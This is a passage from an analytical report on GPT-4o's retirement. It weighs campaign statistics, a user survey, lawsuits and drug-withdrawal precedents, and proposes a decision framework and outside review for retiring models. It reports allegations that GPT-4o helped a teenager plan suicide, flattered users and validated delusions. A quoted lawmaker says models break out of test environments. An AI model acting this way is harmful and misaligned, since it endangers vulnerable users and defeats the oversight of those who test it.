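The percentages differ partly because the studies counted different things, so campaigners could quote higher figures than critics and both would be accurate. Wu's 15% is the share of all posts that gave trust, emotional support or a relationship as a reason to keep the model. Most posts gave no reason, and among those that did, the share was 37%. Lai assigned at least one category to only 611 posts, and attachment appeared in 402 of them, or 66%.

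Lai also found signs of reliance on the model for work in 13% of all posts, and signs of both reliance and attachment in 6%. The boundary between the two is uncertain because Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under reliance for work, while the main text gives it as an example of attachment.

The totals also depend on how researchers classify posts. The campaign's case file from May 2026 appears to describe Wu's collection, since the number of posts and the months match. It counts 4,951 posts that gave a trusted relationship as a reason, while Wu's later paper counts 8,403 in a similar category. That is 70% more, although the share of posts that gave any reason hardly changed, at about 36% to 37%. Wu classified the posts with an AI model, GPT-4o mini, and has so far checked the classification of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using other AI models and one human researcher.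 Wu describes the results as preliminary.

Wu's results show that the campaign was about accountability as well as companionship, contrary to a common impression. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked for access to the model. Users asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%. Lai similarly found language about rights in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that did not. OpenAI might therefore have reduced some of the anger by handling the change differently, even if it had still retired the model.

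None of these studies can show what share of GPT-4o's users felt attached to it or wanted it back. People who liked GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to use the hashtag. Campaigners also circulated petitions, but a signature does not show whether the signer had used GPT-4o, or how often.

### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% depends on who counts as a user. After August 2025, most people with free accounts could not select GPT-4o. The campaigners argue that OpenAI included these people in the denominator, which made demand look smaller. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it had included them.

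The table shows how much this matters, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and an invented figure of 40 million people who could select the model.

| Who is in the denominator | People in it | 0.1% of them | Share of those able to choose GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 million | 800,000 | 2% |
| Only those able to choose | 40 million | 40,000 | 0.1% |

The retirement affected 20 times as many people on the first reading as on the second. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection would equal about 0.8% of the people who chose GPT-4o each day on the first reading and 16% on the second. These comparisons are loose because the accounts posted over eight months and some may have belonged to people who had stopped using the model. The true number of daily GPT-4o users would also be smaller on both readings, since not everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week uses it every day.

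A daily figure also misses occasional users. If everyone who valued GPT-4o used it once a week, the number of people who relied on it would be seven times the daily figure. Rerouting and the default model affect usage too, so a low figure may mean that people preferred GPT-5.2 or that they never changed the setting.

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing how many different people selected GPT-4o in the month before the announcement and how many had the option. The resulting percentage still wouldn't measure how much each person stood to lose.

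### The campaign's survey and testimonies

The campaign's main evidence of benefit is a survey that began in December 2025. It had 604 respondents according to the press release and 645 according to the case file. The survey's organisers, Duchesne and Xu, prepared the findings for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

Three-quarters of respondents said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o, and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among users with disabilities, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Everyone who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs.

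The survey did some things well. It included questions to catch inattentive respondents, asked about life before, during and after stable access, and has public analysis code. But neither the press release nor the case file explains how the organisers found respondents. If they mainly recruited through the campaign, the 1% figure is very weak evidence that harm was rare. Suppose GPT-4o improved the social lives of 3,000 people and damaged those of 1,000. If 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second answered the survey, 600 respondents would report improvement and five would report harm. That is fewer than 1% reporting harm, although the model had harmed a quarter of the people it affected.

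The wording of the survey question could also affect the result. The case file reports that 81% of accessibility users felt "shamed or disempowered" by the safety measures, but it does not print the question. People asked to agree or disagree with that phrase may answer differently from people asked how the measures affected them.

The survey has no comparison group of people with similar conditions who used another model or none, so it can't separate GPT-4o's effect from ordinary recovery, a new treatment or the benefit of having any patient listener. Respondents also rated their earlier lives from memory, at a time when they were worried about losing the model or had already lost it for a while.

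For the same reason, the survey cannot support the claim that GPT-4o's benefit was comparable to that of antidepressants. The claim relies on *R*² values of 8.4% to 12.1%. *R*² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a statistical model accounts for. Researchers measure an antidepressant's benefit against a placebo, and the survey had no equivalent comparison.

The result for GPT-5.2 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people had used the model for about eight weeks at most. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, and the organisers published their report on 6 February. Among accessibility users, 47% said their therapists viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and none reported a negative view. But these are patients' accounts of their therapists' opinions, and patients may be less likely to discuss their use with a therapist if they expect disapproval.

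The campaign has also collected testimonies in an online library, which grew from about 1,070 testimonies in February 2026 to more than 1,300 in May. The testimonies provide examples that a survey would miss, but few could show that the model caused the change they describe. One person writes that their irritable bowel syndrome disappeared after two weeks with GPT-4o, having lasted five years. But in drug trials, many patients with that disorder improve on a placebo.

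The case file lists reduced or abandoned medication among the benefits. A drug reviewer would want to follow up those accounts, because a grateful testimony could come from someone who has benefited and no longer needs a medicine, or from someone who is in danger because they stopped a necessary one with a chatbot's encouragement.

The press release also overstates Lai's research. It says Lai proved that the protest was mathematically predictable and that rights-based protest rose from 14.9% to 51.6% when OpenAI took away choice. Lai compared the wording of posts that were all written after OpenAI had removed the model or was about to. The 51.6% comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 of which also used the language of rights. Lai calls this result suggestive and does not claim to have shown a cause.

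In the survey and testimonies, hundreds of people, many of them disabled, say they lost something valuable. That is enough to justify a proper study, which would have to include people the campaign did not reach.

### What the lawsuits claim, and about which model

The private lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts of harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint names GPT-4o, the default model at the time, and quotes conversations in which the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

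If the quoted messages are authentic and include enough context, they are strong evidence of what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without the model, because a person who discusses suicide with a chatbot may already be in great danger. A court can find a company at fault for dangerous replies without knowing how many other users received them.

Two advocacy organisations, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven more suits in California in November 2025, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. The suits focus on GPT-4o, and their claims include wrongful death and negligence. These organisations look for serious cases, much as the campaign looks for moving testimonies. Seven suits from the same lawyers can't show how common such cases are, though the organisations' involvement doesn't make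 a case false.

According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general called this the first such suit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* connects the complaint's claims about flattery to GPT-4o. Much of the complaint concerns ChatGPT or chatbots in general, including its claims about false legal citations, weak age checks and two attacks in Florida. One attack happened in 2026, when GPT-4o was no longer the default.

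Florida's evidence needs the same scrutiny as the campaign's. The complaint bases its account of the Raine case on the family's lawsuit and its account of a shooting at Florida State University on a suit by a victim's widow, so counting the private suits and Florida's examples separately would count the same events twice. The complaint also cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier. But lonely people may choose to spend more time with a chatbot, so this finding alone doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely.

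*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). The subpoena could give the states logs that neither campaigners nor families can see, though it is not a finding of fault.

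Eight states then sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. These claims concern ChatGPT as a whole. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated their action, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages. Because the eight complaints share text, they are not independent observations, just as posts copied from a user group's template are not.

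| Legal action | Date | Link with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Raine family | August 2025 | The complaint names GPT-4o |
| Seven California suits | November 2025 | The complaints focus on GPT-4o |
| Florida | June 2026 | Claims about flattery concern GPT-4o; many others concern ChatGPT or chatbots generally |
| Eight states | October 2026 | The main claims concern ChatGPT as a whole |

The number of cases is still growing. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions dozens of private suits and one by the Canadian province of British Columbia. Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports that Texas had also sued by late October, but gives no details of the claims. A suit about ChatGPT is evidence about GPT-4o only if the records show that GPT-4o wrote the replies. The date of the replies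 can help identify the model, because GPT-4o was the default from May 2024 to August 2025, but subscribers could choose other models then.

OpenAI told the eight states that no system can be perfect and that it had built protections for young users that many rivals lack. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. Even if accurate, these figures don't refute claims about a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours. The new protections also can't show whether GPT-4o was safe in 2025.

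Support groups collect further accounts from people who say a chatbot reinforced a delusion, and others complain to regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These accounts share the weaknesses of other volunteered reports, and often don't identify the model. GPT-4o's supporters have also asked the FTC to investigate the model's retirement. A regulator's total count of complaints about OpenAI would therefore combine reported harm from ChatGPT with reported harm from losing GPT-4o.

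### How both sets of reports can be true

The same chatbot behaviour can help one person and harm another. A patient, warm chatbot that rarely objects may help someone who struggles with ordinary conversation, but someone who is becoming convinced of a false belief may need it to object. One private suit involves a user whose situation resembled those in the campaign's testimonies. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that Rita Chesterton turned to ChatGPT after her therapist suggested she might be autistic. Her complaint says it validated even her irrational thoughts and made her dependent on it. Whether or not she used GPT-4o, a survey of people who found a chatbot helpful for autism would probably have missed her.

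The two groups may also overlap. A user misled by the model may sincerely describe it as the only one who understands them, and a family may blame a chatbot that had been comforting someone with a severe illness.

Public reports can't show how many people were in each group. The table gives two invented situations that would look the same from outside.

| | More people helped | More people harmed |
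|---|---|---|
| People the model clearly helped | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who write a testimony | 2% | 20% |
| **Testimonies** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| People the model seriously harmed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who complain or sue | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Complaints and lawsuits** | **20** | **20** |

In the first situation, the model helped 25 times as many people as it harmed, while in the second it harmed four times as many as it helped. More testimonies and lawsuits would not show which situation was real.

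OpenAI has, or could collect, much of the missing data. Its published estimates of users in distress cover ChatGPT as a whole, but it could compare the rate among people who mainly used GPT-4o with the rate among people of similar age and usage who chose another model. People who were already distressed may have preferred GPT-4o, so OpenAI should also measure how often each model's replies encouraged a delusion or self-harm.

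The removal in August 2025 allows another comparison, because paying users got GPT-4o back within days while most free users did not. Suppose that signs of crisis rose from 20 to 26 per 10,000 among free users who had relied on GPT-4o, and from 15 to 18 among subscribers who went back to it. The extra rise of 3 per 10,000 among free users would be an estimate of the harm from losing the model. It would be rough, because subscribers differ from free users in other ways and the logs don't include anything after a person leaves ChatGPT. If signs of crisis rose less among free users than among subscribers, losing the model might have protected some free users.

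Logs cover only conversations, so independent researchers would also need to survey a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o, including those who stopped before its retirement. They should ask these people and similar users of other models the same neutral questions about benefit and harm. The best time to start was before 13 February 2026. A survey now would depend on people's memories, but it could still reach former users who never joined the campaign or a lawsuit.

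## Deciding whether to modify, restrict or retire a model

A developer often has to decide what to do about a model before anyone has finished a survey. More people suffer each week the developer waits if users' complaints are right, but acting on mistaken complaints may take something useful from people who had no problem with the model. Drug regulators face the same choice, and case reports have often been the best evidence they had.

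### What regulators knew when they withdrew drugs

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every prescription medicine that companies or regulators had taken off the market for safety reasons since 1950, and recorded the best evidence that existed before each one was first withdrawn. Case reports were the best evidence for 330 of the 462 medicines (71%), though this category could also include some stronger designs, such as case-control studies. Randomised trials were the best evidence for only 27, and systematic reviews for six.

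Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs.

The median delay between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the delays ranged from one to 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. That comparison is biased in favor of newer drugs, because the review could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it had been withdrawn within about eight years. Reports of reactions appeared sooner after launch for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals.

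These figures describe how regulators and companies acted, but they can't show how often the decisions were right, because the review includes only withdrawn drugs. The figure of 71% would be the same whether 300 or 100 of the 330 withdrawals that relied on case reports were correct. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to follow every drug with similar reports, including those that stayed on sale, and establish which ones caused the reported reaction.

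Regulators in different countries may have disagreed about many of these drugs. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The researchers had no data on where each drug was approved, so some of those 179 may never have been sold elsewhere. The six-year delay is also hard to judge. A first report looks like an obvious warning once the drug is known to be dangerous, but at the time it was one of many suspicions, some of which were never confirmed.

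Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators start formal studies sooner and consider temporary suspensions or restrictions. The FDA did something similar with varenicline, the stop-smoking drug for which reports surged after an official notice.

### A warning the FDA took back

The FDA approved varenicline in May 2006. *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (Davies and Thomas, 2016) describes how concern about suicidal behaviour soon grew from anecdotes in the press and on websites, as well as from reports to the agency. On the basis of case reports, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the drug's label in 2009. It also required the makers of varenicline and of bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to investigate the concern in a large trial.

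That trial, EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. Researchers at 140 centres in 16 countries randomly assigned 8,058 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking what. About half the participants had a stable psychiatric disorder, so the trial could examine the people who seemed most at risk. The FDA (2016) published these results:

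| Result | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric event, no psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric event, psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Not smoking in weeks 9 to 24, no psychiatric diagnosis | 25% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Not smoking in weeks 9 to 24, psychiatric diagnosis | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

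People taking varenicline had slightly fewer psychiatric events than those taking placebo if they had no psychiatric diagnosis, but more, by 2.7 percentage points, if they had one. With about 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that increase is also about 2.7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to about five extra events per 100 patients.

The answer also depends on what counts as an event. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, included mild psychiatric events and concluded that bupropion increases them. More than 95% of its data on this question came from EAGLES, whose main analysis counted only moderate and severe events and found no significant increase.

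Varenicline's maker, Pfizer, asked the FDA to remove the boxed warning in 2014. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*, the agency's advisers voted to wait for the trial. In September 2016, after seeing the results, ten of the 19 advisers voted to remove the warning, four to change it and five to keep it. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December but left an ordinary warning on the label because it thought some risk remained, particularly for people with a history of mental illness.

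The 2009 warning was still reasonable, because the reports described suicidal behaviour and the drug stayed on sale while researchers tested the concern. But the warning lasted about seven years and probably did some harm. Davies and Thomas argued that patients and doctors would take it to mean varenicline caused the symptoms. Some smokers may therefore have refused a drug that more than doubled their chance of quitting compared with a placebo. A developer can test a claim about a chatbot's replies in days, so it has less excuse for leaving a precaution in place for years.

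### Steps between doing nothing and retirement

Drug regulators have several options short of withdrawal, and most have an equivalent for AI models.

| Step | Example from medicine | Equivalent for a model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Varenicline's boxed warning | Tell users what changed and which effect the developer is investigating | May cause a nocebo effect and stimulate reports |
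| Changed default | Alosetron only after conventional treatment has failed | Start new chats with another model but let users choose this one | Many people never change a setting |
| Safeguards for some users | British advice against paroxetine for depressed under-18s | Use stricter rules for minors or for conversations that suggest a crisis | Misses some people at risk and restricts others needlessly |
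| Restricted access | Alosetron's prescribing programme | Keep the model only for existing adult users who have read about the risk | Those most at risk may be the keenest to stay |
| Rollback | The temporary return of the old Levothyrox formula | Restore the previous version | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
| Retirement with a transition period | Relyvrio, free to existing patients after its withdrawal | Announce a closing date, let users export their chats and keep a snapshot | Takes the model from people it helped |

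The actions in the table are only roughly ordered from mild to severe. A rollback affects every user, but OpenAI completed one in about a day in April 2025 and could have reversed it as quickly. A permanent age limit affects fewer people but may stay in place for years.

The developer's response also has to match the fault. Restoring an older Claude model in August 2025 would not have fixed the bad answers, because they came from faults outside the models. If complaints come mostly from people in distress, a safeguard for those conversations may solve the problem without changing anything for other users. The developer should then tell people when a different model is answering or different rules apply. Otherwise users may start complaining about secret changes, as they did when OpenAI rerouted sensitive conversations.

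A transition period should be long enough for users to replace what they are losing. Someone who uses a model to draft emails can switch in an afternoon. A disabled person who has built a daily routine around it may need months, and a teacher may need to wait for the end of term. The developer can use its survey to ask users how long they need before it sets the date.

### How likely does the claim have to be?

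The developer can err by acting on a false claim or by waiting when the claim is true. Let *A* be the loss from the first mistake, *W* the loss from the second and *p* the probability that the claim is true.

If the developer acts, the claim turns out to be false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it waits, the expected cost is *pW*. Acting is better when

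*pW* > (1 − *p*)*A*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *W*)

The developer should act when the probability that the claim is true exceeds the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly waiting.

Both quantities measure how much worse the mistake is than the right decision. Retiring a harmful model prevents harm, but it also takes the model away from people it helped. *W* is therefore the harm that retirement would have prevented minus the benefit those people would have lost.

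In this invented example, users organize to complain that an update has made a chatbot confirm false beliefs. In the past, 5% of the developer's updates had a fault this serious. A surge of complaints this large followed 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, so a surge like this is three times as likely if the claim is true. Before the complaints, the odds that the claim was true were 5 to 95. Multiplying them by three gives 15 to 95, a probability of 15 ÷ 110, or about 14%.

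| Action | Cost if needless (*A*) | Cost of wrongly waiting (*W*) | Threshold | Does 14% exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rollback | 10 | 90 | 10% | Yes |
| Permanent retirement of the updated version | 60 | 90 | 40% | No |

The claim is still probably false, but a rollback makes sense because it is easy to undo. Its expected loss is 0.86 × 10, or about 9, compared with 0.14 × 90, or about 13, for waiting. Permanently retiring the updated version would have an expected loss of about 52.

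A temporary rollback also gives the developer time to replay conversations on both versions. Suppose this test detects the fault 80% of the time when it exists and reports a fault 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the test reports a fault, the odds that the fault exists rise eightfold, and its probability becomes 56%. That exceeds the 40% threshold, so the developer should retire the update if it can't be repaired. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%, and the developer can restore the update.

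This decision depends on estimates that may be wrong. If only 2% of past updates had been faulty, the same reports would give a probability of about 6%, too low for a rollback. A developer that can't defend an exact prior probability can instead calculate how high it must be to justify a rollback. In this example the threshold is 3.6%, and it may be easier to agree on whether the prior is above that than on a precise estimate. The developer should also write down its costs before complaints arrive, because someone who already knows which answer they want can choose costs that produce it.

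Some people will object that the rule adds up harms and benefits across different people, so a small convenience for millions of users could outweigh one user's death. A developer that finds this unacceptable can set limits that no benefit overrides, such as refusing to offer minors a model it knows encourages self-harm, and use the rule only for decisions within those limits.

### Should organized reports count for less?

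One view is that a developer should heavily discount organized reports because the campaign selects which reports are sent. In the example, the complaints count as evidence because they are three times as likely if the claim is true. If a user group would have produced the same complaints whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 5%. People who are fond of an old model, for example, might campaign against its replacement however good it was.

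Large numbers of complaints can also mislead a developer that treats them as independent. Suppose one report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.1. A hundred independent reports would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000, but a hundred copies of one template might multiply them by little more than 1.1. If developers give in to large numbers of complaints, other groups will learn to produce them.

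The opposing view is that organized users deserve more attention because they are often the people most affected. They use the model every day and may notice faults that a general test misses, as Claude's users did. A change that harms a small group barely affects the average user, so the group may have to organize before anyone listens. If organizing made complaints worthless, a developer could dismiss a problem as soon as the affected users organized.

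Both views are partly right, because the value of a report depends on the question. A genuine transcript is good evidence that the model sometimes does something, no matter who collected it. The number of reports from a campaign is almost useless for estimating how often it happens, but the people affected are the best witnesses to how bad the effect is for them. The developer should therefore give little weight to the number of reports but still read them.

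Testimony can change the decision even when it doesn't change the probability. Suppose accounts from people who value the updated version prompt the developer to survey a random sample of users, and the survey shows that the harm from a needless retirement would be 135 instead of 60. The threshold for retirement then rises from 40% to 60%. With a probability of 56%, the developer should no longer retire the version, and restricting access may be better.

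### Who should decide

A developer that judges its own product may leave out losses that fall on other people. In the example, wrongly waiting causes a loss of 90. If users bear two-thirds of that loss and the developer counts only its own 30, its threshold for a rollback rises from 10% to 25%. It would then keep the update at a probability of 14%, even if it had estimated that probability honestly.

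Self-interest can bias a developer against a model as well as for it. An old model uses computing power that the company could use for a newer one, so the company may too readily believe that the old model is harmful and too readily doubt that it helps people. The company probably has the opposite bias about a profitable new model.

A company's financial interest in an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. *FDA Drops Black Box Warning on Pfizer’s Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix* (Keown, 2016) reports that Pfizer had fought the varenicline warning for years and that its shares rose when the FDA removed it. The trial mostly supported Pfizer's position. But The Hospitalist reports that the company and the FDA interpreted the trial data differently, and that the advisers heard both interpretations. Users of an AI model usually hear only the developer's interpretation of the evidence.

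Sending every decision to an outside body would be too slow, since a dangerous update may need to come down within hours. The developer should make quick, reversible decisions itself. An outside reviewer should examine decisions to retire a model permanently, and decisions to do nothing about a credible report of serious harm. The reviewer could require the developer to:

- keep a snapshot of the model and the settings that users had
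- disclose how many people used it and how many complained, with and without prompting
- replay conversations that the reviewer chooses
- survey a random sample of current and former users
- publish its reasons, its estimates of the costs and the date on which it will reconsider

The reviewer needs access to unpublished data and an income that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That condition is too weak, because an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A public body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all large developers. It also matters who writes these rules.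 Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety.

### What the bills before Congress would do

Members of Congress have made similar arguments against letting companies judge themselves. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs objects that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

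*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on the most capable AI models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
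| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

These bills mainly address much larger dangers than those users usually report after a model change. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Poor sleep after an update would not meet this definition, even if it affected thousands of users. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against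 third parties, but this may not help users who say a chatbot harmed them. Most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A developer could therefore probably retire a chatbot with two weeks' notice under any of the three bills without justifying its decision to an outside reviewer. State laws on frontier AI don't fill this gap. Illinois now has one, as do California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A separate federal bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, comes closer to addressing what users and families report. It responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and would require protective design features and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff.

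Even so, the July FRONTIER Act included a procedure that would suit decisions about ordinary harms. The government could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the full order only with a fresh finding. It had to give reasons for each order, state what would end it, and justify it if the developer challenged it. If a developer followed the same procedure for its own restrictions, none would continue just because nobody had reviewed it.

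The government has already acted without such a procedure. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could examine how a company handles complaints about model changes, but only if their assignment includes it.

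### A checklist for deciding

1. If people may be in serious danger now, take a reversible step today and complete the rest of this list afterwards.
2. Save the exact version that users had, with its instructions, settings and routing rules.
3. Write down the claim: which model, what effect, which users and since when.
4. Put model changes, news stories, campaigns and changes to the reporting form on one timeline. Sort complaints by when the effect began as well as by when they arrived.
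5. Combine repeat reports from the same person, and run each analysis with and without prompted reports.
6. Find out how many people used the model. If that number is unavailable, don't turn complaints into a rate.
7. Read the best-documented reports in full, and check whether any transcript proves the fault by itself.
8. Search the logs for people who didn't complain. Survey a random sample of current and former users about both benefit and harm.
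9. Replay conversations on both versions through the systems that users reach, and don't tell the raters which version wrote each reply.
10. Estimate the probability that the claim is true, and see whether a different starting estimate would change the decision.
11. Estimate the cost of acting needlessly and the cost of wrongly waiting for each possible step. Include what users would lose.
12. Rule out steps that don't address the fault, then choose the one with the lowest expected cost.
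13. Tell users what will change, when, why and how certain the developer is.
14. Set an end date for every temporary measure, and state in advance which result would reverse it.
15. Before retiring a model permanently or dismissing a credible report of serious harm, give the evidence to an outside reviewer.
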